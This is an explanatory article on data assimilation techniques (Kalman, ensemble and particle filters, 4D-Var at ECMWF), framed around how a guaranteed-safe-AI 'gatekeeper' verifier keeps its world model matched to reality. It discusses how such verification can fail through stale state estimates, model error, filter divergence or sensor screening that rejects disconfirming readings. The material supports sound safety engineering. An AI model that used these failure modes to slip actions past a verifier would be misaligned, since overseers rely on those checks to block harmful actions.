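# Data assimilation and state estimation: keeping an AI verifier's world model accurate through observation

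## Why would a verifier's world model need repeated observation?

Data assimilation combines a model's forecast with new observations to estimate the present state of a system. Weather services do it every few hours so that each forecast starts from something close to the actual atmosphere, and satellite trackers do much the same for orbits. Control engineers call the task state estimation. It is needed because even a very good model drifts away from the system it describes when it runs on its own.

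The same drift is a problem for a family of proposals for making advanced AI safe, in which an AI system may act only after a separate component, the verifier, has checked the action against a mathematical model of the world. If the model no longer matches the world, an action can pass the check and still do harm.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the gatekeeper

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and gave it a general definition. The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the world changes, including in response to the AI's actions. A safety specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The strongest guarantee is a formal proof. A guarantee can also be an upper bound on the probability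 of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right value as computation increases.

A verifier needs a world model because harm happens outside the computer. Without one, it can check only how an AI's outputs relate to its inputs, for instance that a program never returns a negative number. To check a rule against injuring people, it needs a model that connects outputs to their consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover every future effect that bears on the specification, though it can leave out the rest of the world. Where feasible, it should include too many possible outcomes rather than too few. Nobody can predict people's behaviour precisely, so where the system includes people, the model may simply list things they might do, and the proof must then hold for each.

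The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, built a programme around the idea. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), called the checking component a "gatekeeper". Adapted versions of the most capable AI models would write an auditable model of the task and its surroundings, search for proofs, and train a controller whose behaviour is suited to proof. A small, formally verified program would check the proofs, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found them. If the main controller failed verification, a more cautious backup would take over, with guarantees that cover a wider range of situations.

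The thesis also describes the typical form of the statements that the gatekeeper would prove: if some condition A is true of the system's state at time t0, then the probability of some condition B at a later time t1 lies within a certain range. A proof search can establish this if-then statement but not A itself, so someone has to measure the system to find out whether A is true at t0.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that the agency had cancelled the strand meant to develop specialised AI for the workflow because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the needed skills anyway. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the new director, Ammann, reports that £18 million moved from that strand to mathematical tools,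 and concedes that a timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, with cybersecurity first, and ends in late 2027. Its total budget is £59 million, of which eight cybersecurity projects receive £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. The agency dropped a planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications (software that controls physical processes such as power grids), but the first round of those projects will run to completion.

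The change of course makes observation a less pressing problem for the programme, because much of a computer program's state sits in memory, where a verifier can in principle read it exactly. The state of a power grid is spread over thousands of kilometres, and operators know it only through instruments. Ammann still includes such systems among the later targets and retains the idea of checking incoming observations against the model while a system runs.

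### What a proof leaves open

Even for software, a proof holds relative to a model. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 specified entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a modelled environment of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Within those limits, the proofs rule out certain kinds of crash, but they don't cover a physical chip that departs from the modelled one. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have already broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware. The proofs in those cases were correct for the modelled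 machine, which differed slightly from the real one. For this reason, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes the match between the verified model and the implemented system among the factors that determine how good formal verification is as evidence of safety.

That match can fail in several ways, and an example from navigation helps to tell them apart. A ship's navigator out of sight of land estimates the ship's position by dead reckoning, which starts from the last known position and adds the distance the ship must have covered at its speed and heading. The ship's position is the **state**, which in general means the values of all the variables that a model tracks at one moment. The rule for moving the position forward is the **dynamics**. If the ship was at a known point at noon and has headed due north at 10 knots (nautical miles per hour) ever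 since, the **forecast** for three o'clock is a point 30 nautical miles north of the noon position. Forecasters call a short forecast like this the **background** when it is the best estimate before new observations come in.

At three o'clock a lighthouse comes into view. If the forecast were right, it would be straight ahead, 10 miles away. The navigator takes a compass bearing, which is an **observation**, and finds the lighthouse about 17 degrees to the left. The difference between the observation and the model's prediction of it is the **innovation**. One bearing shows only that the ship is somewhere along a line, so the navigator needs a bearing on a second landmark to find where. The corrected position is the **analysis**, and the next stretch of dead reckoning starts from there.

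The ship was three miles east of its forecast position, and the navigator might have gone wrong in any of the following ways.

The noon position may have been three miles off. That is **state error**, a difference between the model's present state and the world's. The rule for projecting the ship's position forward was correct, but it carried any error in the noon position into later estimates.

Or a current may have pushed the ship east at one knot for three hours. This is **model error**, an error in the rules themselves. The noon position was correct, but the reckoning assumed that a ship travels exactly where its bow points. Rules that are right at first can also become wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who grow more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, so that an early safety estimate no longer applies.

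The model may also lack a variable. This overlaps with model error, since the current could also be called a missing variable, and adding it to the state would remove the drift. A worse case is a missing variable that doesn't affect the ones being tracked. An unlit fishing boat lying across the ship's course doesn't change any lighthouse bearing, so the navigator can fix the ship's position perfectly every five minutes and still hit the boat.

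The split between state error and model error can be written exactly. Let x(k) be the world's state at step k, m(k) the model's state, and a(k) the action at that step. Let F stand for the world's true rules and M for the model's. The world moves to x(k+1) = F(x(k), a(k)), and the model moves to m(k+1) = M(m(k), a(k)). Subtracting one from the other, and adding and taking away the same term, gives

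x(k+1) − m(k+1) = [F(x(k), a(k)) − F(m(k), a(k))] + [F(m(k), a(k)) − M(m(k), a(k))]

The bracket that contains only F is the old state error after one more step, because it applies the same true rules to two different starting points. The bracket that contains both F and M compares two sets of rules from one starting point, so it is the model error added in this step. Model error at one step therefore becomes part of the state error at the next, and someone who sees only the total error cannot tell from one wrong prediction which of the two caused it.

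The ship's inherited error stays the same size. A navigator who starts half a mile off is still half a mile off three hours later, apart from whatever the current adds. In many other systems, small errors grow. In the atmosphere, errors along some combinations of variables double again and again, so the dead-reckoning example understates how quickly an uncorrected model can become useless. Better physics would not remove the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues place models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law at the ambitious end of their scale of world models. Such a model would have almost no model error, but it could still start from the wrong state.

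### How the guarantee wears away

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a world model should represent its own uncertainty, and that the safety guarantee should weaken as that uncertainty grows. They give a simple formula for this in a footnote. If the safety specification covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, then a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is provably safe relative to the model will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − e)^n.

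If the model is right at all n steps, the proof applies and the policy stays safe. The chance that the model is right at all n steps is a product of n factors, each at least 1 − e.

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the result is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, so a model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time supports an assurance of only about 0.37 over a thousand steps. The figure is 0.90 over 100 steps and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000. To promise 99 per cent over a thousand steps, the designers would have to reduce e to roughly 1 in 100,000. An AI agent may take its steps very quickly, so the assurance could fall within a short time.

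The figure of 0.37 is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, so the chance of disaster may be below 63 per cent. Many errors in a model are harmless, and a policy may stay safe by luck or by a wide margin, but the proof guarantees no more than 0.37. The bound also depends on what "wrong with probability at most e per step" means. Multiplying the factors is valid if e limits the chance of an error at each step given that none has occurred so far. If e limits only the chance of an error at each step taken alone, the guarantee falls to 1 − ne, which is zero with the same numbers.

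The formula also assumes the model is as reliable at step 1,000 as at step 1. This is optimistic for a model that nobody corrects, because its state estimate goes out of date. In an invented example, if e starts at 0.001 and doubles every 100 steps without observation, the floor falls to 0.37 after only 300 steps and is practically zero after 1,000.

### What re-grounding can and cannot do

Re-grounding means correcting the world model's state from new observations before the verifier uses it again. Suppose each correction in the invented case brings e back to 0.001. Re-grounding every 100 steps then raises the floor at step 1,000 from practically nothing to 0.24, and re-grounding every 10 steps raises it to 0.36. More frequent correction adds almost nothing, because the remaining 0.001 limits the floor to 0.37. That remainder comes from causes other than the age of the state. Observation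 can therefore stop e from growing, but getting it below its starting value takes better rules, a fuller list of variables, or more accurate instruments.

Cutting a long run into short ones also doesn't help much unless the world is observed in between. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited time, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Proofs over short horizons are easier to find, but with e fixed at 0.001, ten runs of 100 steps have the same combined floor as one run of 1,000. The break between runs is valuable because it allows time to measure the world and to stop if the measurements look bad. That benefit is lost if the verifier starts the next proof from its own old forecast.

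Dalrymple's thesis calls for guarantees that cover a whole family of plausible initial conditions, so a verifier does not need to know the state exactly. With such a guarantee, an ageing estimate makes the verifier less useful before it makes it less safe. Suppose a reef lies two miles to one side of the planned course. A navigator who knows the ship's position to within half a mile can show that the course clears the reef from every point where the ship might be. If the uncertainty grows to five miles, no such proof exists, and a gatekeeper that accounts for this uncertainty has to block the course even though it may be safe. Fresh bearings shrink the family of possible positions and make the proof possible again. A gatekeeper that doesn't widen the family as the estimate ages is dangerous because it will keep approving courses based on an outdated position.

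Wrong rules are harder to deal with. If a navigator doesn't know about a one-knot current but takes a fix every half hour, the current never puts the estimated position off by more than half a mile, plus the error of the fix itself. Frequent observation limits the position error but doesn't correct the rule, and the navigator may never learn that there is a current. The fixes keep falling east of the forecast, so a navigator who records these differences, called innovations, can work out the current and add it to the reckoning. But someone (or some algorithm) has to ask why the innovations all point the same way. Even this wouldn't reveal the fishing boat, because no bearing carries any information about it.

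Re-grounding also cannot undo harm. If a ship has already hit a reef, a new position fix comes too late to prevent the collision. An observation protects only against actions the verifier has not yet approved, so when the harm would be irreversible, the measurement has to enter the model before the action goes ahead.

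## How does a filter combine a prediction with a measurement?

The navigator in the dead-reckoning example discarded the forecast position once two bearings gave a fix. This makes sense if the fix is far more accurate than the forecast. But a bearing taken from a rolling deck also has errors, and when neither source is exact, the best estimate lies somewhere between them. A filter calculates this estimate each time a new measurement arrives.

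For one variable the calculation is short. The usual yardstick of uncertainty is the **variance**, the average squared error. Its square root, the standard deviation, is the size of a typical error. Suppose the forecast has variance P, the measurement has variance R, and the two errors are unrelated. If the navigator moves the estimate from the forecast towards the measurement by a fraction K of the distance, the result has variance

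(1 − K)²P + K²R

The combined variance is smallest when K = P/(P + R), and it then equals (1 − K)P. Engineers call the fraction K the **gain**. If the forecast is typically 2 miles off and the fix 1 mile off, then P = 4, R = 1 and the gain is 0.8. The combined variance is also 0.8, so the typical error is about 0.9 miles. That is slightly better than the fix alone, so even a poor forecast improves the estimate.

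### The Kalman filter

The engineer Rudolf Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, extended this weighting to many variables and to measurements that keep arriving. The Kalman filter assumes that the world and the instruments obey

x(k) = M x(k−1) + w(k)

y(k) = H x(k) + v(k)

Here x(k) is the state at step k, a list of numbers, and the matrix M holds the model's rules. The term w(k) is the **process noise**, a random disturbance that represents model error, meaning whatever the rules leave out. The list y(k) holds the observations, the matrix H converts a state into the readings that perfect instruments would give, and v(k) is the measurement noise. An action with a known effect adds a known term to the first equation, which shifts the forecast without adding uncertainty, while any uncertainty about the action's effect goes into w(k).

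When there are several variables, a **covariance** matrix replaces the single variance. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each variable, and its other entries show how the errors of each pair of variables vary together. Q is the covariance matrix of the process noise, R is that of the measurement noise, and P is that of the error in the estimate.

The filter alternates between two steps, and *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), a review of the field, gives the equations for both. With f for forecast and a for analysis, the prediction step is

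mᶠ(k) = M mᵃ(k−1)

Pᶠ(k) = M Pᵃ(k−1) Mᵀ + Q

The first line runs the model forward from the last analysis. The second does the same for the uncertainty: M stretches or shrinks the old errors, and Q adds new ones. When the observations come in, the update step is

K(k) = Pᶠ(k) Hᵀ [H Pᶠ(k) Hᵀ + R]⁻¹

mᵃ(k) = mᶠ(k) + K(k) [y(k) − H mᶠ(k)]

Pᵃ(k) = [I − K(k) H] Pᶠ(k)

Here ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns, ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse, the counterpart of dividing by a number, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged. The bracketed term in the line for mᵃ(k) is the innovation. If the instrument directly measures a single variable, the gain reduces to P/(P + R).

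The matrices let the filter correct variables that nobody measures, as long as those variables are included in the state. Suppose the state of the ship includes both its eastward position and the unknown current. At noon the navigator knows the position to half a mile (variance 0.25) and guesses that the current is zero, give or take a knot (variance 1). An hour later, any error in the current has added to the error in the position, so the position's variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and its covariance with the current is 1. A fix that is also good to half a mile then puts the ship one mile east of the forecast. The gain is 1.25/1.5 = 0.83 for the position and 1/1.5 = 0.67 for the current, so the filter moves the position 0.83 miles east and raises the estimated current from zero to 0.67 knots. The current's variance falls from 1 to 0.33, even though only the position was measured.

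The Kalman filter is optimal under strict conditions. The rules and the link from state to observations must be linear. Both kinds of noise must average zero, follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and be independent of each other and from one step to the next. The user must know M, H, Q and R and start from an estimate whose covariance is correct. When these conditions hold, the analysis is the exact average of the possible states given every observation so far, and no other estimate has a smaller average squared error. If only the Gaussian condition fails, the filter is still the best method that uses the measurements linearly, but a nonlinear method may be more accurate.

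The observations y(k) appear only in the equation for the state. The covariance and the gain depend only on M, H, Q and R, so an engineer could calculate them before taking any measurements. The computed variance reliably measures the filter's error if those four matrices are right, but if they are wrong, even a long run of bad predictions will not change the variance.

### A single variable whose errors grow

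Suppose that a single variable is multiplied by 1.2 at each step, so that an uncorrected error doubles in just under four steps. Let the process noise and the measurement noise both have variance 1, and let an instrument measure the variable at every step. The equations become

Pᶠ = 1.44 Pᵃ + 1

K = Pᶠ/(Pᶠ + 1)

Pᵃ = (1 − K)Pᶠ

The factor is 1.44 because variances are squares, and 1.2² = 1.44. With a measurement variance of 1, Pᵃ happens to equal K.

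If the initial estimate is poor, with variance 10, the first forecast has variance 15.4 and the first measurement reduces it to 0.94. The next three measurements bring the variance down to 0.70, 0.67 and 0.66, where it stays. If the starting value is known exactly, the variance after each measurement rises from zero to the same 0.66. In this steady state, the variance grows to 1.95 before each measurement and returns to 0.66 after it, since the growth of old errors and the new process noise add as much in each step as the measurement removes. The steady forecast variance Pᶠ satisfies Pᶠ = 1.44Pᶠ/(Pᶠ + 1) + 1, which simplifies to Pᶠ² − 1.44Pᶠ − 1 = 0 and has the positive solution 1.95.

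The gain settles at 0.66. If the last analysis was 5, the forecast is 6. A reading of 7.5 gives an innovation of 1.5, and the new analysis is 6 + 0.66 × 1.5, or about 7. The instrument alone would give an error variance of 1, and adding the model removes about a third of it. With the model alone, errors would grow without limit.

If the instrument fails just after an update, the forecast variance rises to 1.95 after one step, 3.8 after two, 15.9 after five and about 110 after ten. Over those ten steps, a typical error grows from 0.8 to 10.5. About 25 of the 110 comes from the error already present when the measurements stopped, whose variance has grown 38-fold. The other 85 comes from process noise that entered during the gap and also grew. A perfect final measurement would have reduced the variance by less than a quarter.

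When the instrument comes back, the gain is 0.99 and a single reading reduces the variance from 110 to 0.99. Recovery is quick because the instrument measures the whole state and the rules are linear. The computed variance also stays correct throughout the gap, so a gatekeeper could use it to decide how much to widen the family of starting states. The same arithmetic applies when measurements are regular but further apart, except that the variance grows more before each correction.

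A disturbance that doesn't average zero biases the analysis. Suppose something missing from the model pushes the variable up by 1 at every step, as the current pushed the ship. The analysis settles at an average of 0.57 too low. The innovations average about 1.7, always in the same direction, but the computed variance remains 0.66 because it doesn't depend on them.

### When the rules are not linear

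For few systems of interest can a fixed matrix M describe how the state changes over time. The oldest way to handle the rest is the **extended Kalman filter**, which forecasts the state with the full nonlinear model and the covariance with a linear approximation. At each step, it replaces M with the model's slopes at the current estimate, which are how much each forecast variable would change if each current variable changed slightly.

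The approximation is good when errors are small enough that the rules are nearly linear over that range, but it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose the rule squares the variable, and the current estimate is 0 with a variance of 1. The slope of the square at 0 is zero, so the extended filter forecasts exactly 0 and, apart from process noise, assigns the forecast no uncertainty. The square actually has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The extended filter therefore needs observations often enough to keep errors small.

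The other obstacle is the size of the covariance matrix. For a state of a million variables, which is modest for a weather model, the matrix has a trillion entries, and the filter must propagate all of them through the model at every step. *Data assimilation for chaotic dynamics* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the extended filter is hardly usable for high-dimensional systems and that the ensemble Kalman filter has to replace it.

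Evensen introduced the **ensemble Kalman filter** in 1994. It runs the model many times from slightly different starting states and uses the spread of the runs to represent the uncertainty, so it doesn't need to store the covariance. The prediction step moves each run, or member, forward with the full nonlinear rules. The update step calculates a covariance from the members, uses it in the usual gain formula, and corrects each member with its own innovation. According to *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences*, about 100 members are enough in many applications.

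Each member has to receive a slightly different copy of the observation, with random noise of covariance R added. In the one-variable example, if every member moved towards the same reading, each deviation from the average would be multiplied by 1 − K, and the variance would drop to (1 − K)² × 1.95 = 0.22 instead of the correct 0.66. The added noise contributes the missing K²R = 0.44. Other versions of the filter avoid the random noise by rescaling the deviations.

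A hundred members are still a tiny sample for a million variables, and unrelated variables will appear correlated by chance. For two unrelated variables of variance 1, the review shows that the squared error of the sample covariance averages 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of members. With 100 members, a typical false correlation is therefore about 0.1. A pressure reading in Lisbon would then slightly shift the estimated wind over Tokyo.

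The shift is small, but the update also reduces the computed variance over Tokyo, as if the reading had provided information about the weather there. If the forecast and the readings are equally accurate, each irrelevant reading removes about half a per cent of the variance. A hundred of them remove nearly 40 per cent without reducing the real error.

**Localisation** removes false correlations by assuming that distant places are unrelated. One method multiplies each entry of the covariance by a factor that falls from one to zero with distance. Another updates each place using only the observations near it. Both also remove any true long-range correlations, and they can disturb physical balances such as the one between wind and pressure. Localisation also needs a meaningful measure of distance. The correlation between air pressure in two towns weakens as the distance between them grows, but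 it isn't obvious what "far apart" would mean for bank accounts or computers on a network.

Localisation leaves some sampling error, which forecasters deal with through **inflation**. They multiply the covariance by a factor slightly above one, or equivalently move every ensemble member slightly away from the average. The ensemble filter in *Auto-differentiable data assimilation* (Adrian, Sanz-Alonso and Willett, 2026) combines localisation and inflation by multiplying the tapered sample covariance by (1 + φ), where φ sets the amount of inflation.

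Large systems need both remedies. Without them, according to the review, the ensemble filter almost always loses track of the real state. Carrassi and colleagues give another reason for inflation that applies even when sampling is not a problem. A filter that corrects only some directions of the state leaves errors in the rest, and the dynamics carry part of those errors back into the corrected directions. The usual covariance equation for such a filter omits this leakage, so it systematically underestimates the error.

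### Particle filters

The ensemble filter still corrects its members with a linear formula based on averages and covariances, which can describe some situations very poorly. If a ship has passed an island in fog and the navigator doesn't know on which side, the average of the possible positions is on the island, where the ship can't be. Variational methods, which many weather services use to find the most probable state, would pick one side.

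A **particle filter** can keep both possibilities alive. It represents the uncertainty by a large number of complete guesses at the state, called particles, each with a weight. The standard version, the bootstrap filter that Gordon and colleagues published in 1993, repeats three operations:

1. **Propagate.** Move every particle forward with the full model, including a random draw of the process noise.
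2. **Weight.** Multiply each particle's weight by the likelihood of the new observation, that is, by how probable the observation would be if that particle were the true state. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
3. **Resample.** Draw a new set of particles from the old one, with each particle's chance of selection equal to its weight, and give the new particles equal weights. Likely particles are copied several times and unlikely ones disappear. The process noise separates the copies at the next step.

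If three particles are at 4, 6 and 7, and a reading of 7 has Gaussian noise with variance 1, each particle's likelihood is proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d is its distance from the reading. The weights are then 0.007, 0.375 and 0.618, so the estimate is 6.6, and resampling will almost certainly drop the particle at 4.

This procedure doesn't require linear rules or Gaussian noise. As the number of particles goes to infinity, the result converges to the exact distribution of the state given the observations. It would be the natural choice for a verifier that has to consider every plausible state if it didn't need so many particles.

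### Why the weights collapse

In systems with many observed variables, one particle tends to end up with nearly all the weight, even when the other particles are good. Van Leeuwen's *Aspects of Particle Filtering in High-Dimensional Spaces* gives an example with two particles. One differs from every observation by 0.1 standard deviations and the other by 0.2, so both fit the data extremely well. With M independent observations, their weights are proportional to exp(−0.005M) and exp(−0.02M). For 10 observations, the second particle has 86 per cent of the first one's weight. For 1,000 observations, a moderate number in the geosciences, it has about three ten-millionths of the first one's weight.

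This happens because a particle's likelihood is a product of one factor per observation, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per observation. As terms are added, the sums for different particles spread further apart, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of terms. The weights are exponentials of these sums, so a modest difference between two sums becomes a very large ratio between the weights.

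Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, tested whether using many particles would help. They simulated single updates with 10, 50 and 100 variables, using 316, 17,676 and 100,000 particles respectively. The weights still collapsed, with the largest moving towards one. When they used heavy-tailed measurement noise, which reduces the weights of distant particles less sharply, the weights collapsed more slowly but still did so in runs of up to 400 variables and 3.2 million particles.

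Snyder and colleagues calculated in *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) that a particle filter needs at least 100 billion particles to estimate 200 independent variables, each with variance 1 and measured by an instrument with noise variance 1. Every update would therefore take at least 100 billion runs of the model, compared with about a hundred for an ensemble Kalman filter. The required number of particles grows exponentially with the variance of the log likelihood, which measures how strongly the observations favor some particles over others.

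A later lecture paper by Snyder, in *Particle filters, the “optimal” proposal and high-dimensional systems*, gives an approximate formula for the collapse. If τ² is the variance of the log likelihood and N the number of particles, the average of one over the largest weight is about

1 + √(2 ln N)/τ

In the 200-variable example, τ² is 500. With a thousand particles the formula gives 1.17, so a single particle typically holds around 86 per cent of the weight. With a million particles it still holds about 81 per cent, because the formula depends on N only through the square root of its logarithm.

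Resampling doesn't solve the problem, because it copies particles according to their weights. After a collapse, it produces a thousand copies of one state, and a gatekeeper that used the particles as its set of plausible states would be checking the action against a single guess. A better scheme uses the new observation to steer the particles before weighting them. Snyder compared this with the standard method in 10, 40 and 160 dimensions, using 1,000 particles in each case. Steering made collapse less frequent in all three, but the number of particles required still grows exponentially.

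*Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008) proves that collapse depends on an effective dimension, not simply the length of the state, and that this dimension is smaller when the variables are closely related. This does little to help weather forecasters. *What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us* (2015) points out that they typically have millions of observations, so even a moderate contribution from each makes τ² very large.

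In numerical experiments, Carrassi and colleagues found that the number of particles a particle filter needs seems to depend on the number of directions in which errors grow or persist, not on the size of the state or the number of observations. A verifier for a plant with thousands of variables but only three or four unstable directions might therefore be able to use a particle filter. The evidence so far comes from small test models.

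### Filter divergence

A collapsed particle filter has almost no computed uncertainty but may still be far from the truth. If this persists, the filter's actual error grows well beyond its computed error, and because the computed error is low, new measurements get too little weight to correct the estimate. Engineers call this **filter divergence**. All the approximations described above can cause it. A straight-line forecast of the covariance can miss real uncertainty, and a small ensemble loses variance to false correlations. The simplest cause is a designer who trusts the model too much and sets Q too low.

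The one-variable example shows how much damage this does. The true process noise still has variance 1, but the filter now uses a different value. The table compares the variance the filter computes after each measurement with the actual variance. In the last row, both the true growth factor and the filter's are 1 instead of 1.2.

| Growth factor | Assumed process noise | Gain | Computed variance | Actual variance |
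|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 1.2 | 1 (correct) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.69 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 0 (after 100 measurements) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 33 |

With an assumed noise of zero and a growth factor of 1.2, the gain falls by half but doesn't vanish, because the filter's equations include the unstable model's growth factor and so account for old errors getting bigger. The estimates are still worse than the raw measurements, with an actual variance of 1.88 compared with 1. A designer who sets a safety margin of three computed standard deviations would expect the true state to fall outside it about 3 times in 1,000, but it would do so about 23 times in 100.

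The last row shows full divergence. A model with a growth factor of 1 and no process noise describes a constant, and the best estimate of a constant is the plain average of all the measurements so far. The hundredth measurement therefore gets a weight of one hundredth. But the true variable has been wandering the whole time, so that average is a poor estimate of its current value. The typical error is 5.7, while the filter computes an error of 0.1. With every step, the typical error grows and the computed one shrinks. A correct filter would have held the variance at 0.62.

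Even at a growth factor of 1.2, the measurements can lose nearly all their influence for a while if the filter also starts out too certain. Suppose the assumed noise is zero and the initial variance is one millionth. After ten measurements the gain is still only 0.00004, and the actual variance is about 85, as it would be without any measurements. The computed variance grows by a factor of 1.44 per step, but the gain takes about 35 steps to reach half its final value. By then a typical error is in the hundreds. A verifier would have this problem if it treated its starting state as exactly known and its rules as exactly right.

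The table also shows that setting Q too low is more dangerous than setting it too high. Setting it four times too high raises the actual variance only from 0.66 to 0.76, and the computed variance is then larger than the actual one. The actual variance stays below 1 however high Q is set, because at worst the filter just follows the instrument. There is no such limit when Q is too low and the model treats old errors as stable. The drawback of a high Q is that a gatekeeper will block some safe actions.

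Inflation can correct the gain here too. If the designer leaves the assumed noise at zero but multiplies the forecast variance by 2.05 at each step, the gain returns to 0.66, the value for the correct filter. The right factor is hard to know in advance. Forecasters usually find it by running the filter many times with different settings, which takes a lot of computation. Adrian and colleagues automate the search with a method that runs the filter over a stretch of observations, measures the mismatch between analyses and observations, and adjusts the inflation and the model's own parameters to reduce that mismatch.

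Such tuning is possible because the innovations contain information that the covariance equations don't use. In the example with zero assumed noise, the filter's equations predict an innovation variance of 1.44, but the actual variance is 4.7. The difference shows that something is wrong, though it doesn't by itself show whether the fault is in Q, the rules or the instrument.

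## How do weather services keep their models tied to the atmosphere?

Weather forecasting applies these ideas on a very large scale. European states founded the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in 1975 to produce forecasts up to ten days ahead. Its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), has a state of about a billion variables, such as the temperature, wind and humidity at each point of a global grid. A full Kalman filter could not handle a state of that size, so ECMWF has used four-dimensional variational data assimilation (4D-Var) since 1997. Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues explain in *From space to forecast* that without any assimilation, forecasts would soon be little better than local climate averages.

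### One assimilation cycle

ECMWF's main cycle moves forward 12 hours at a time. Each cycle begins with the background, a short forecast from the previous analysis that retains information from earlier observations, including some made days before.

ECMWF receives about 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million available to the IFS after quality control, according to Modigliani and colleagues. Most come from some 90 satellite instruments, and the rest come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. The mix keeps changing. ECMWF's *New observations April – June 2026* lists four additions, including a satellite radar that measures clouds and rain.

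Quality control removes most of the available observations. In experiments reported in *Continuous data assimilation for global numerical weather prediction* (Lean, Hólm and colleagues, 2020), the system used only about 7 per cent of them. Readings taken close together tend to share errors, so forecasters thin them out to avoid counting the same error many times. The software also rejected readings that were contaminated by cloud or too far from the forecast.

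The distance test catches broken instruments, but when the forecast is badly wrong, it also makes correct readings look faulty. Lean and colleagues may have seen a hint of this. Their system repeated its checks several times during one analysis, and they suspect that early mistakes about cloud affected later checks and shifted tropical temperature forecasts by around 0.01 degrees. The shift was tiny, but a gatekeeper that screened its sensors this way could reject the readings that show its model is wrong.

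The observations that pass still need **bias correction**. 4D-Var, like the Kalman filter, assumes that errors average zero, but a satellite instrument may read consistently high or low. Forecasters estimate this offset and subtract it. However, a persistent gap between instrument and model can come from either, and always attributing it to the instrument would hide the model's faults. Measurements from stations, balloons, aircraft and buoys help forecasters identify the source. This is one reason they remain essential even though satellites supply most of the data.

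The system then has to compare each observation with the model. Satellites measure radiation, not temperature, so the **observation operator**, which plays the role of H in the Kalman filter, uses the model's temperature, humidity and cloud to calculate the radiation that the instrument should have measured. Forecasters used to convert the measured radiation into temperature profiles and assimilate those instead. *Fifty years of data assimilation at ECMWF* reports that at most forecasting centres the profiles had a neutral effect at best. The conversion mixed in climate averages, and forecasters could not describe the resulting errors properly. Better operators also let forecasters use satellite readings from cloudy and rainy areas, which they once discarded and which are now among the most valuable.

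The comparison yields the innovations. From these the system calculates the analysis, and the next forecast starts there.

### What 4D-Var minimises

4D-Var finds the analysis by searching. It considers possible states at the start of a time window and looks for the one whose forecast agrees best with both the background and all the observations in the window. A **cost function** measures the disagreement:

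J(x₀) = ½ (x₀ − xᵇ)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x₀ − xᵇ) + ½ Σₖ [y(k) − G(k, x₀)]ᵀ R(k)⁻¹ [y(k) − G(k, x₀)]

Here x₀ is the candidate state at the start of the window and xᵇ is the background for the same moment. B is the covariance of the background's errors, written Pᶠ in the Kalman equations. The first term grows as the candidate moves away from the background, and it grows fastest in directions where the background is reliable.

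The second term sums the mismatch between the model and the observations over the sub-intervals k of the window, with y and R defined as in the Kalman filter. G(k, x₀) is the model's prediction of the observations at time k, which the system calculates by running the forecast from x₀ to k and then applying the observation operator.

The one-variable model from the Kalman example, which multiplies its variable by 1.2 at each step, shows how this works. Suppose the background is 6 with variance 2, and an instrument with variance 1 reads 7 at the start of the window and 11 two steps later. The cost of a starting value x is

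(x − 6)²/4 + (7 − x)²/2 + (11 − 1.44x)²/2

The minimum is at x = 7.23. Without the second reading it would be at 6.67, so a later observation has corrected the estimate of an earlier state. The later reading also has about twice the weight of the first (1.44² = 2.07), because any error in the starting value has grown by 44 per cent by then and is easier to detect. Lean and colleagues give the same reason why observations near the end of the real system's window are especially important.

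ECMWF's previous method, 3D-Var, treated all the observations in a time window as simultaneous. 4D-Var uses the model to link readings from different times, so it can estimate variables that nobody measured. If successive satellite images show a band of moist air in different places, only certain winds could have carried it there, so 4D-Var adjusts its wind estimate.

A longer window includes more observations, but in a chaotic system it also makes the search harder. Small changes in the starting state lead to very different forecasts, so the cost function develops several minima and the search may settle in the wrong one. ECMWF began with a 6-hour window and later extended it to 12 hours.

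The formula contains no term for model error, so it treats the model's rules as exactly right within the window, which amounts to setting the process noise to zero. A short window limits the harm, but it didn't prevent persistent temperature errors in the stratosphere. **Weak-constraint 4D-Var** estimates a correction to the model along with the state. ECMWF credits it with reducing those errors and has since extended it to the lowest part of the atmosphere and the surface.

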